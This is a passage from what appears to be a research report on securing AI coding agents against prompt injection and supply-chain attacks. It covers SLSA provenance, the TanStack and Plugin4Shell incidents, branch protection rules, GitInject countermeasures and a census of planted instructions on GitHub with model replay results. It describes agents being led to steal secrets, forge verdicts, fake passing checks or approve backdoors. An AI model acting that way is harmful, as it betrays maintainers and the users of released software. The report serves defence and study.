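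These lines are ordinary text in the commit message. A developer can delete one before committing, and an attacker can add one to make their own code look like an agent's. A signature makes later changes to the line detectable, but doesn't prove that the line was accurate when the commit was signed.

Copilot's session link provides more evidence because it leads to a log on GitHub's servers. GitHub (2026) says the log lets users understand what the agent did during a task and now shows setup steps such as copying the repository and starting the firewall. An investigator who found that the agent had read issue 41 just before adding an unrelated login route would have a good lead.

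But the log would identify the attacker's instruction only if it preserved the exact text that the agent received. In the attack that adnanthekhan reported in 2025, a link to the issue would have led only to the innocent request, which the attacker had restored. Keeping every input would also be risky, since an agent's prompt can include private code and passwords. And the log would mostly help after an attack, unless reviewers read it before they merged the commit.

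### What a provenance attestation adds

A commit signature covers the source, but clubs install a finished package. To link the two, a build service can issue a provenance attestation, a signed record of where, how and from which source it built the package. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a widely used framework, sets requirements for such records. Its Build track defines three levels above zero.

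| Build level | What the build service must do | What an attacker must do to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record how it built the package | Forge the record, which is trivial |
| 2 | Run the build on a hosted platform and sign the record | Mount a deliberate attack, which may still be easy |
| 3 | Also isolate builds from each other and keep signing secrets away from the build steps | Exploit a flaw that is beyond most attackers |

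Requiring an attestation from a project's release workflow would have helped against several earlier attacks, but only if users' tools checked for it. The malicious durabletask packages of May 2026 did not come from the project's release workflow, so tools that required the attestation would have rejected them. The same check could have stopped cline 2.3.0.

If an attacker hijacks Ana's agent and Tomasz merges the backdoor, the workflow will build exactly what is in the repository when Ana publishes a release. The attacker doesn't need to forge the attestation, because it correctly names Tidewell's repository, its release workflow and the commit. A club that verifies it will find nothing wrong. Even a level 3 build only guarantees that the package matches the source and build instructions.

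SLSA's current version, 1.2, also has separate levels for source code, which are more relevant to this problem. SLSA's *Source* says that at level 2, the hosting platform must issue a record of when each change was made, who made it and which controls applied. At level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch, either the person who uploaded it and one reviewer, or two reviewers.

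Because only humans count as trusted people under the rule, the number of people who must review the same backdoor depends on whose account the agent uses. If Ana's agent works under her login, she counts as the uploader and Tomasz's approval is enough. If a bot account uploads the change, Ana and Tomasz both have to review it. Fewer people at Tidewell would therefore review an agent's code when its involvement is harder to see.

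A project may also permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review. SLSA requires that nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code, and its examples are Dependabot, which updates dependencies, and programs that move code between repositories. An outsider who can't change a coding agent's program can still change what it does by writing an issue. Exempting an agent because it seems to meet SLSA's requirement would therefore remove review of the commits that most need it, those made by a hijacked agent.

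SLSA leaves the exact format of source records to the hosting platforms. It doesn't require the records to include the agent's prompt or a fingerprint of each text the agent read, but GitHub could add either without waiting for a new version of the framework.

### Validly attested malware from TanStack

On 11 May 2026, the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign showed that malicious packages could have genuine attestations. The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for web applications. According to GitLab, they released two of each, a few minutes apart. The worm then spread to more than 170 packages.

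The attackers used a pull request, not a hijacked coding agent. SLSA (2026) explains in an analysis on the framework's own site that they opened it from a fork, and that a badly configured workflow ran its code with the project's privileges. That code poisoned the cache that the release workflow would later restore. Khan had shown that a similar attack was possible at Cline. When the release workflow ran, the attackers' code took an identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish the packages. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch.

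SLSA says npm's built-in provenance reaches only build level 2, so several reports were wrong to say these attestations met level 3. It also says a platform that met level 3 would have blocked the poisoned cache. SLSA has an interest in defending its framework, but its requirements do forbid one build from tampering with another's cache. Projects on GitHub currently reach level 3 by calling a shared workflow, so they still have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

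These packages would have passed a check for the expected repository and workflow. Both runs that published them ended in failure, which was a better clue. The workflow's tests had caught a problem, but the stolen token had already been used to publish the packages. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. An independent rebuild from the same source would also have exposed it by producing a different package.

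Neither method would catch the backdoor from Ana's agent. The release run would succeed, and anyone who rebuilt Tidewell from its source would get the same backdoor. But a hijacked agent can also start an attack like the one on TanStack. Cline's triage agent ran in a job that could poison the release cache, so text planted in an issue could lead to a malicious package with a valid attestation, without any malicious commit.

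### Plugin4Shell, a pin that nobody checked

Developers extend coding agents with plugins, which can add both instructions and programs. Red Hat (2026) warns that Claude Code plugins run with all the user's permissions, and describes a setup where each installation fetches the latest code. Some marketplaces instead pin a plugin to one reviewed commit by its hash, a 40-character fingerprint of that version. If the plugin's owner later adds malicious code, users should still get the reviewed version until the marketplace approves a new one.

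On 17 September 2026, researchers at Air Security disclosed that this protection had failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, and named the flaw Plugin4Shell. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that the agents asked Git for the pinned commit but never checked which commit they received. A Git branch can have a commit hash as its name, and in three of the agents Git could follow such a branch instead of the commit. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could therefore substitute other code while the agent reported the reviewed version. Gemini CLI had a similar flaw in a different step.

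The substitution could also reach plugins that people had already installed. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the agent fetched a plugin again when the marketplace moved its pin to a newer commit. Air built working attacks on all four agents. It also cites 925 skills (packages of instructions for an agent) as evidence that attackers could get control of a trusted plugin or skill. Those skills had been taken from their original maintainers and had reached 134,000 agents, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). These takeovers don't show that anyone has used Plugin4Shell in a real attack.

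Air, which sells its own plugin marketplace, calls this the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, though the Rules File Backdoor of 2025 has a better claim to that description. The attack also depends on where the plugin's code is hosted, because GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, while Bitbucket and self-hosted servers allow them. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub cited this restriction in its response, and that the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts.

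The fix adds one check, in which the agent compares the commit it fetched with the pin and stops if they differ. Anthropic added this check in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when Air published its findings. Google is retiring Gemini CLI without a fix and advises users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity.

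## Branch protection and limits on what an agent may write

Branch protection rules set who may change a branch and which reviews and checks must come first. They can keep a hijacked agent's commit off the default branch even if the commit has a valid signature. The hosting platform's server enforces the rules, so they still apply when the model obeys planted text. They mostly act on the fourth of the five steps in an attack, when the change enters the repository. Blocking an attack earlier requires limiting what the agent reads and which tools and credentials it has.

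### The main rules and how they fail

GitHub groups its rules into rulesets, each covering the branches or tags that match a pattern. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes the rules as of August 2026.

Suppose a stranger hijacks Ana's agent through issue 41, and the agent tries to push a backdoor straight to Tidewell's default branch. A rule that requires pull requests blocks the push. On its own, this rule doesn't require anyone to approve the pull request, so an agent with permission to merge could open one and merge it immediately. The rule also doesn't protect branches that don't match its pattern, such as the side branches that Miasma infected.

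Required approvals close the first gap by blocking a merge until people with write access approve the change. If the agent uses Ana's login, Ana counts as the author and can't approve, so Tomasz has to. If the agent opens the pull request from a bot account, Ana may be able to approve it herself, and a rule requiring one approval then lets the same person direct the agent and approve its work. The attacker could also open a pull request from his own account and have a hijacked agent with Ana's login approve it in her name.

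By default, Tomasz's approval remains valid when the agent adds another commit. An administrator can turn on a setting that cancels approvals whenever the pull request's diff changes, which GitHub recommends to projects that worry about someone adding malicious content after approval. Another setting keeps the old approvals but requires one from someone other than the last person to push. Unless an administrator has restricted who may dismiss reviews, anyone with write access can also dismiss Tomasz's review if he requests changes and is then unavailable. That includes an agent with Ana's login.

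A project can require code owners, the people listed in its CODEOWNERS file, to approve changes to workflows, lock files and instruction files. According to GitHub's documentation, GitHub uses the copy of CODEOWNERS on the branch that would receive the change, so a contributor shouldn't be able to remove an owner in the same pull request that needs that owner's approval. Once merged, however, such an edit applies to later pull requests. CODEOWNERS therefore needs an owner too, because attackers may try to change it, as hackerbot-claw did through Datadog's agent.

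Listing code owners has little effect unless someone also turns on GitHub's separate option to require their approval. If a file has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough. GitHub also has a rule that requires approvals from chosen teams for chosen files. However, a team set to zero approvals is only notified, and a later pattern in the list can exempt files that an earlier one covered. Projects under a personal account can't use this rule because they have no teams.

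Required checks block a merge until chosen tests or scans pass. They can catch a backdoor that breaks a test, though the scanner CodeQL missed the removal of Django's security fix. Any person or connected program with write permission can normally set the result of any check. A hijacked agent could therefore report a pass for tests that never ran. An administrator can prevent this by accepting results only from a particular app, but that may not help if the agent runs in a CI workflow and its token belongs to the same app as the tests.

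Rulesets ban forced pushes by default, which prevents anyone from overwriting a branch's history or pointing the branch to commits that nobody approved. This would have blocked AgentHopper's forced pushes to any branch the ruleset covered. Version tags, which the tj-actions attacker moved, need a separate ruleset.

The roles, teams and apps on a ruleset's bypass list may ignore all of these rules. Tidewell might add its release bot to the list so that it can update version numbers without a pull request. If the triage agent later used the same app, an outsider who hijacked the agent could skip every rule in the set. If the list included administrators and Ana were one, the agent on her laptop could do the same.

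GitHub also offers push rulesets, which reject any commit that changes listed files, anywhere in a repository or its forks. A project could use one to stop agents from changing workflow files by putting people but not bots on the bypass list. However, GitHub restricts push rulesets to private and internal repositories on certain paid plans, so public projects, where any stranger can file an issue, can't use them.

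### GitHub's rules for Copilot

GitHub restricts its hosted Copilot agent even in projects that have set up no rules. According to GitHub's documentation of June 2026, the agent can push to only one branch. If someone mentions it in an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch, and otherwise it pushes to a new branch whose name starts with "copilot/". The agent can't run Git commands itself or mark its pull request as ready for review, and neither it nor the person who requested the work can approve the pull request. The agent never receives comments from people without write access, but a maintainer can still assign it an issue that a stranger wrote, as in the Trail of Bits attack.

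On 13 March 2026, GitHub began letting administrators turn off the approval that CI workflows need before they run on code from Copilot coding agent. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that waiting for approval slows down testing. GitHub warns in its settings guide that without approval, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. adnanthekhan had predicted that tired developers might automate this approval, and administrators can now skip it with one setting.

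Copilot's code reviewer gained influence over the summer of 2026. In June it began reading the AGENTS.md file at the root of a repository (GitHub, 2026). In August GitHub extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent (GitHub, 2026). Since 1 September administrators have been able to count Copilot's approval toward the required number of approvals (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). This option is in public preview and off by default. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, and administrators can limit its approvals to certain files.

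If Tidewell required one approval and let Copilot approve everything, Ana could ask Copilot to write a change, get Copilot's approval and merge the change without Tomasz. This assumes that GitHub counts Copilot's approval on pull requests from Copilot's own agent. If the reviewer loads AGENTS.md from the pull request instead of the default branch, a contributor could also write instructions for the reviewer. Tidewell would be safer if it let Copilot approve only documentation, but it would have to exclude instruction files, which are often Markdown too.

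### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab's agents normally use a token that combines two accounts: the service account that does the work and the account of the person who started it. GitLab's *Composite identity* documentation from the second half of 2026 explains that the agent can do only what both accounts are allowed to do. The service account has the Developer role, so an agent started by a Maintainer, which is a higher role, still has only a Developer's permissions. Under GitLab's strictest default-branch setting, a Developer can't push to that branch. GitLab's *Make it possible for Duo service accounts to push first commit* reports that this restriction stopped agents from starting work in an empty repository.

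GitLab's *Developer Flow* describes an agent that can turn an issue into a draft merge request. GitLab names the person who started the agent as the merge request's author, even though a service account opened it. *Composite Identity*, a guide for GitLab's own developers, explains that authors can't approve their own merge requests by default, so naming the service account as author would have let the person approve work they had directed.

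The person is also the committer of changes that the agent pushes directly with Git. This matters if Tomasz opens a merge request and Ana has an agent revise it. Ana isn't the author, so she can approve the revision unless the project has turned on a separate rule that stops committers from approving.

These safeguards are weaker when nobody starts the agent by hand. For scheduled runs, the service account's role is the only limit on what the agent can do. When an automatic trigger starts the agent, the service account is both author and committer, so the person who set up the schedule may be free to approve the result. GitHub instead attributes an automation's pull requests to whoever created the automation, and that person can't approve them.

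GitLab runs these agents in temporary pipelines that by default can contact only the GitLab server. But GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* warns about setup commands in the configuration file agent-config.yml, which run outside the agent's sandbox with the token of whoever starts the agent, not whoever wrote the commands. If a hijacked agent got a malicious edit to this file merged, it could later run commands with a maintainer's token. GitLab recommends making trusted reviewers the code owners of the file.

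GitLab's guides to these agents don't describe an equivalent of GitHub's approval button for CI workflows. Drozdov's April 2025 code change, *Put allow_composite_identities_to_run_pipelines behind ff*, refers to a setting that controls whether agents' identities can run pipelines. Projects should check their settings rather than assume that a person will see an agent's code before it runs.

Protecting an agent's branch can expose secrets to an attacker who hijacks the agent. GitLab gives protected variables, which are often secrets, only to jobs on protected branches. In December 2025, GitLab's agents were working on branches whose names began with "workloads/". GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workloads/\* branches create UI clutter and scalability concerns* notes that if a project protected those branches, the variables could appear in the agents' jobs.

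### Separating the job that reads from the job that writes

NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* advises designers to "assume prompt injection", that is, to treat all model output as if an attacker could control it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) applies much the same assumption to GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents such as Copilot, Codex and Claude Code in CI.

If Tidewell's triage agent ran in this system, it would read the new issue in a job with read-only access to the repository, no secrets and a short list of network addresses it could contact. To label the issue, the agent would write a request for a separate job with write access. A check described in GitHub's *Threat Detection* would first look for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. The second job would then perform only the operations that the maintainers had declared in advance, such as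 adding a label or a comment. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) calls these operations safe outputs.

An outsider who hijacked this agent couldn't make it push a commit, because the agent has no write token and the final job has no operation for pushing commits. The system also ignores pull requests from forks by default, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. That would block the route GitInject used, but a project that wants automated reviews of outside contributions has to allow pull requests from forks.

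The separation protects the codebase less when the agent's task is to write code, because the maintainers then have to allow pull requests, and a pull request can contain a backdoor. GitHub describes the threat check as AI-powered, so it may miss the backdoor. Even a harmless-looking output can be dangerous if a more powerful agent reads it, as in RyotaK's attack with a token that could write only to issues.

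Ana's laptop has no such separation. NVIDIA recommends that people approve sensitive commands and that agents working without oversight run in a separate virtual machine with little network access. It considers a development container (a lighter form of isolation on the same computer) less effective.

### Caches, release keys and instruction files

A project can block the cache attack that Khan found at Cline by giving the release job its own cache or by having the job download its libraries fresh each time.

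Cline's nightly keys also made it easy to bypass the approval on its production release workflow, so an approval should control access to the publishing key itself. Nightly builds need a key that can't publish to production users, which may require a separate package or publisher account. Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them, but the TanStack attackers took one from a running release job and used it immediately.

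A code owner can keep a malicious instruction file off the default branch by refusing to approve it, but this doesn't protect an agent that has already loaded the file from the unmerged pull request. The workflow therefore has to exclude proposed instruction files before the agent starts.

### What GitInject's countermeasures stopped

Isbarov and colleagues tested several of these limits against nine attacks delivered through pull requests. Four stole credentials, four made the reviewer miss a flaw, and one increased the cost of using the model. They also checked whether each limit disrupted five normal review tasks, and ran every attack and task five times.

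| Countermeasure | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Normal tasks that still worked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Keep the workflow token off the machine's disk | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 3 | 4 |
| Review only contributors on a trusted list | 0 | 4 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Token off disk, restricted tools and no Markdown files | 2 | 4 |
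| The same three plus the trusted list | 0 | 3 |

Keeping the token off the disk takes one line in the workflow file and did not disrupt any of the normal tasks. It stopped three of the four thefts. In the fourth, the attack took Google's API key from the memory of a running program. Restricting the agent's tools stopped all four thefts because each relied on a shell command, though there might still be other ways to reach the credentials. The tool restrictions did not prevent any of the four manipulated reviews.

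The trusted list stopped all nine attacks because they came from people who weren't on it. Those people got no automated review, so the list restricts who can use the reviewer more than it makes the reviewer safer. It also wouldn't help against a malicious instruction file that someone had already merged.

Limiting the agent to giving advice stopped it from merging pull requests on its own. The attack success rate in the table did not change, because the researchers counted an attack as successful if it leaked a credential, wasted money or made the reviewer miss a flaw.

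Isbarov and colleagues recommend combining the first three limits for projects that want fully automatic reviews of outside contributions. An attack through the pull request's text could still mislead the reviewer, and an attacker could still waste money. Removing Markdown files may also become less effective as products add other ways to instruct an agent. Gemini CLI already loads custom commands from another file type, though the researchers didn't test an attack through it.

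### Limiting actions by where the text came from

A system can record where each piece of text came from and limit what the agent may do after reading it, instead of ignoring all text from strangers. The program around the model has to keep this record, since Ye and colleagues found that models judge a passage more by how it sounds than by its label.

Filtering is the simplest use of such a record. GitHub withholds outsiders' comments from Copilot's agent, and its diagram of GitHub Agentic Workflows shows "integrity filtered" inputs. A less drastic design lets the agent read a stranger's text but limits its tools afterward. Once issue 41 entered the prompt, the program would mark the session as untrusted and ask Ana before the agent pushed a commit, changed a workflow or contacted a new address. But most useful sessions include outside text, such as an issue, a library's README or a web page.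 Ana might have to confirm so many actions that she stopped reading the requests.

A stricter design uses two models. One receives only Ana's request and plans the steps: read the issue, edit the booking code, run the tests and open a pull request. The other reads the issue but has no tools, and can return only limited information, such as which page shows the wrong time. The stranger can't add a step to the plan because the planning model never receives his text. This design suits routine jobs but makes debugging harder, since a programmer often has to read an error message or a bug report before deciding what to do next.

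Neither design can detect whether the requested code is malicious. A bug report is supposed to influence the code, and the request to remove Django's security fix would have fitted an ordinary plan to edit a file and open a pull request. Tracking origins can stop such a request from also changing the release workflow, but someone still has to judge the edit itself.

The record must also follow the text, not just the page it appears on. Otherwise an attacker can edit a maintainer's issue, as in RyotaK's attack, and the system will trust the edited text. If Ana copies a stranger's report into her own request, a simple system will also treat the whole request as hers.

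The loss of usefulness depends on how much outside text the agent needs. An agent restricted to a trusted list can't serve outsiders. Letting it read their text with fewer tools available would preserve some of that service, but the agent would need more confirmations or work less flexibly.

### The controls applied to one attack

GitInject's demonstration with the flawed security module ended with Claude's review, which omitted the flaw because Claude followed the instruction file in the pull request. The table shows how the attack could continue to a merge and a release, and marks which effects Isbarov and colleagues tested.

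| Step | Control | Effect on this attack | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A stranger submits the flaw and the instruction file | Reject pull requests that change instruction files | Stops it, but also rejects useful updates to those files | No |
| 2. The reviewing agent loads the file | Review only contributors on a trusted list | Stops it by giving outsiders no automated review | Yes |
| 2. The reviewing agent loads the file | Remove Markdown files before the review | Stops it, at some cost to normal reviews | Yes |
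| 3. The agent obeys and leaves out the flaw | Restrict the agent's tools | None | Yes |
| 3. The agent obeys and leaves out the flaw | Use a more resistant model | Claude Opus 4.7 resisted in all five runs | Yes |
| 4. The flaw enters the default branch | Let the agent advise but not merge | Prevents an automatic merge, but the review is still wrong | Yes |
| 4. The flaw enters the default branch | Require a code owner's approval for security code | Stops it only if the owner finds the flaw | No |
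| 4. The flaw enters the default branch | Ban direct and forced pushes | None, because the flaw arrives in a pull request | No |
| 5. The flaw reaches users in a release | Require approval before a job receives the publishing key | Little, unless the approver examines the code again | No |

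## How often attacks occur and which models obey them

These controls matter more when outsiders often try to hijack agents and the agents often obey. In a census published in November 2026, Nakibly and Babo counted the attempts on GitHub. They then replayed the attacks against current models.

### 43 attacks in 142.7 million items

The census covers about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. It includes every public issue and pull request that appeared between June and September 2026, about 95 million in total. The rest come from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and go back to August 2025.

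Nakibly and Babo first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection. A month of text yielded 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms, such as chance wording and security reports that quoted an attack. They therefore searched for text that GitHub does not display, regardless of its wording, and found some in about 4.9 million items. One language model flagged 34,448 of these as possible instructions to an agent, and a stronger model kept 13,141. Of those, 7,890 contained only wording from the project's own submission form, which GitHub copies into every new issue or pull request. The researchers read the other 5,251 individually and ended up with 2,281 findings of hidden text aimed at AI.

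The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of those items as attacks, but Nakibly and Babo read them by hand and found that only 32 were. They found 11 more attacks among items the model had given a milder label.

Most of the 2,281 findings are harmless. Two thirds are notes that projects leave for their own agents. Others ask an AI reviewer to write in a certain language, or tell contributors' agents to leave part of a form to a person. Only 43 are attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Counting the entries in Nakibly and Babo's list by goal and target gives this breakdown:

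| Goal | Triage agent | CI agent | Review agent | Any agent that reads the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal secrets | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| Divert the agent to a side job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 17 | 5 | 2 | 19 | 43 |

One account posted 11 of the 16 diversions on one day, telling any agent that took up the issue to follow the account and star its repositories before fixing anything. The other 32 attacks appeared over about a year, and many show some preparation. Nine of the 43 named the target agent's own tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only from the project's workflow files. Nineteen targeted repositories of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

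On 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, and only one targeted project had removed an attack. Closing an issue does not delete its text, so an agent that reads old issues can still come across the planted text.

### How many attackers wanted a code change?

At least one of the 43 attacks (2 percent), and probably no more than five (12 percent), included a request for a malicious code change. Nakibly and Babo's list has no column for such requests. The one clear case was a request for a hidden bonus in the Discord game bot. Eleven bait issues contained requests for stars and followers along with an ordinary fix, and the paper does not describe the goals of the remaining four diversions. The other 27 attacks were attempts to obtain secrets or false verdicts. The researchers were looking for requests for malicious code, since the first model's list of possible objectives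 included inserting a backdoor.

Only a small share of the attacks that have been caught on GitHub therefore tried to make a hijacked agent write the malicious code itself. This fits the incidents of 2026, in which attackers mostly stole a credential and did the rest themselves. Forged verdicts can also help a later attack on the code. One of Microsoft's repositories, for example, contained planted instructions for a triage agent to report that an issue had passed the check meant to stop untrusted input.

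Attackers may find it easier to copy the notes that projects and their agents leave for each other. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check. Anyone who can comment can type the same marker. If a project's automation relied on a marker to merge changes without checking who wrote it, an outsider could get a malicious change merged without fooling a reviewer. The researchers saw no attack that copied a real marker, and they did not check whether the projects verify authorship. But the rate of such notes between a project and its agents grew fivefold from June to September.

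The count of 43 is a lower bound. In issues, pull requests and comments, the census covered only text hidden in HTML comments. It left out visible text, titles, commit messages, source code and instruction files, so it would have missed an attack like Khan's on Cline, which used an issue title. It also included only a small sample of comments, because GH Archive no longer records most of GitHub's activity. The undercount may be worst for code changes, because a request to relax a check can pass as an ordinary bug report and doesn't need hiding, while a visible request for a workflow token would look suspicious.

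On the other hand, some of the 43 were probably researchers' tests. Six sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack worked. Nakibly and Babo counted these six because the services can also receive real secrets.

The number of attacks shows no clear trend over the four months of complete data, with 15 in June (including the eleven bait issues), then 5, 8 and 4. On the wider web, Google found 32 percent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, though most of the injections it saw were unsophisticated.

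### Replaying the attacks on five models

To test whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo gave each one to five models. Each model got a short prompt describing the targeted agent's job, the text of the issue or pull request, and imitation tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. They recorded which tools the model tried to use in its first response.

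GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model from OpenAI, obeyed eight of the 43 attacks, one of them only partly. GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 obeyed none. Luna obeyed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Seven of its eight failures occurred when it was acting as a triage agent. Projects tend to choose small, cheap models for triage, which runs on every new issue, so the agents that strangers can reach most easily may also be the most likely to obey an attack.

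When the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model carried out any of the attacks. Removing every comment would also delete the notes that projects write for their own agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only comments written by outsiders.

Some of the resistance consisted of giving no answer, which also left the legitimate task undone. Opus did this in 22 of the 43 cases and Sonnet in 16. An undone task hardly matters when the attacker wrote the whole issue, but text planted in a comment might stop an agent from working on a genuine issue.

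Each model faced each attack once. Even for attacks exactly like these, no successes in 43 tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8 percent. The attackers had not adapted their texts to these five models. A real project's prompts and tools could also make an agent more or less vulnerable.

The test is weakest on code changes. All of Luna's failures were thefts or forged verdicts, so no model was seen carrying out the backdoor request to the game bot. But an agent usually reads the existing code before adding a feature, so a model that was going to write the backdoor might not have shown it in its first response.

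### Running poisoned code in 20 repositories

An agent can also help an attacker by running malicious code already in a project. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how the user's choices affect this risk. Their benchmark, CIPR, uses 20 real repositories with added code that sends a system file to a test server. They combined these with four tasks, four ways of phrasing the request, three sets of added guidance and two ways of placing the malicious code, for 1,920 cases. In the main tests, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 could run anything without approval.

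| Task | Data stolen | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and run the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent preparing to install a project inspects the build file, but treats test files as something to execute. When the agent had no added guidance and had read the poisoned file, the theft succeeded 51.3 percent of the time during testing and 26.4 percent during installation. How the agent treats the files may well explain some of this gap, but the type of file could too, because the researchers put the code in a build file for the installation task and in a test file for the other three. The difference in success rates between running tests and fixing a bug is firmer evidence that the task matters, because both used test files.

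The phrasing of the request had a smaller effect. The theft rate ranged from 20.5 percent for very terse requests to 26.5 percent for requests full of typing errors, a difference that barely reached statistical significance. Terse requests seem to help only because the agent does less. In one case the researchers traced, the agent given a fuller request ran six test commands and reached the malicious code, while the one given a terse request ran two and did not.

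Adding security rules to the agent's guidance made it warn the user more often, but the data theft succeeded about as often. With no added guidance, the agent warned in 10.5 percent of cases and the theft succeeded in 22.6 percent. With ordinary guidance plus security rules, the agent warned in 14.8 percent and the theft succeeded in 22.3 percent. The warning often came after the code had run. A rule that told the surrounding program to stop until the user had read the warning might have been more effective.

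A newer model did not help either, at least within Codex, where GPT-5.5 had a rate of 23.0 percent without added guidance. The program around the model seemed to matter more. GPT-5.4 let the theft succeed in only 7.7 percent of cases when it ran in OpenCode, an open-source agent. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 6.6 percent. But according to the paper's inventory of runs, OpenCode completed fewer tasks than Codex, and Claude Code completed none. Either the scoring was faulty or these agents sometimes stopped before they reached the malicious code, so their lower rates may not mean that they resisted the attack.

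The outcome measured in these cases was data theft, not changes to code, though a program running with the agent's permissions could also edit the project. Most of the attacks did not depend on persuading the model. To prevent them, a model has to recognise malicious code before running the file, which is a different skill from ignoring a planted instruction.

### What the developers report

AI companies now publish injection tests in system cards, their reports on new models. Anthropic included such tests in the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a general benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built. They show how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts:

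| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

Single attempts to attack Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time. Results for Opus 4.5, an earlier model, suggest fast progress. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Gray Swan's attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within 100. The two sets of attacks may differ, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

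The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. When it operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8 percent after one attempt and 78.6 percent after 200. By July, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

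ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who gives an attack success rate of about zero for the model combined with an injection detector and Claude Code's auto mode. A project that runs the model in its own workflow may not have the detector or auto mode, so his figure may not apply to it. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol against jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to talk a model out of its rules. That doesn't establish how well Astra resists instructions planted by third parties.

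An independent test gave much worse results. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports that researchers added a malicious step to the setup instructions in 500 real README files. Agents built on Claude, GPT and Gemini models carried out the step about 84 percent of the time when it was worded as a direct command. The rate was about 91 percent when the step was in a document two links away from the README. None of the fifteen people who reviewed some of the files identified the malicious step.

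### Will better models be enough?

These results may mean that stronger models are removing the problem. In 2025, AIShellJack's planted rules worked up to 84 percent of the time against Cursor, while in 2026 the two strongest models that Isbarov and colleagues tested resisted every attack in their main comparison. If so, even newly written attacks should work less often on each generation of models. Successful hijacks should increasingly occur in projects that use old or small models, and attackers will probably turn to methods that don't depend on a model obeying them, as Miasma's operators largely did.

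The other reading is that attackers will adapt and new attacks will keep succeeding, particularly those that look like ordinary work. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes one such attack. The repository contained no malicious code, but its setup process produced an error, and the agent applied the project's suggested fix, which fetched malicious commands from elsewhere. On this reading, scores on published benchmarks should keep improving, while people who can experiment on the newest model keep finding ways to hijack it.

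Under both readings, old attacks should fail on new models, so Nakibly and Babo's replay can't show which is right. A more informative test would give skilled attackers several months with one model and compare their success rate at the end with the rate at the model's release. If the rate stayed close to zero, that would be strong evidence that better models are enough.

Low rates also give less protection against an attacker who doesn't care which project he gets into than against one targeting a single project, because he can try many agents. If he tried 10,000 agents once each and the 0.2 percent rate for Opus 5 held, about 20 would obey, which may be enough for him.

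The evidence supports the optimistic reading for the blunt demands that make up most of the census, provided that projects use the stronger models. There is much less evidence for it when the attack seeks a malicious code change, because a model that recognises injections may still accept a harmful bug report. Models that are better at programming should make fewer such mistakes, but none of these benchmarks measures how often models make them. Przymus and colleagues measured this in 2025 with deceptive bug reports, but on only one agent. Repeating their test on Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would reveal more about the risk of malicious commits than another benchmark of stolen secrets.

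## Hijacked agents compared with insiders and stolen accounts

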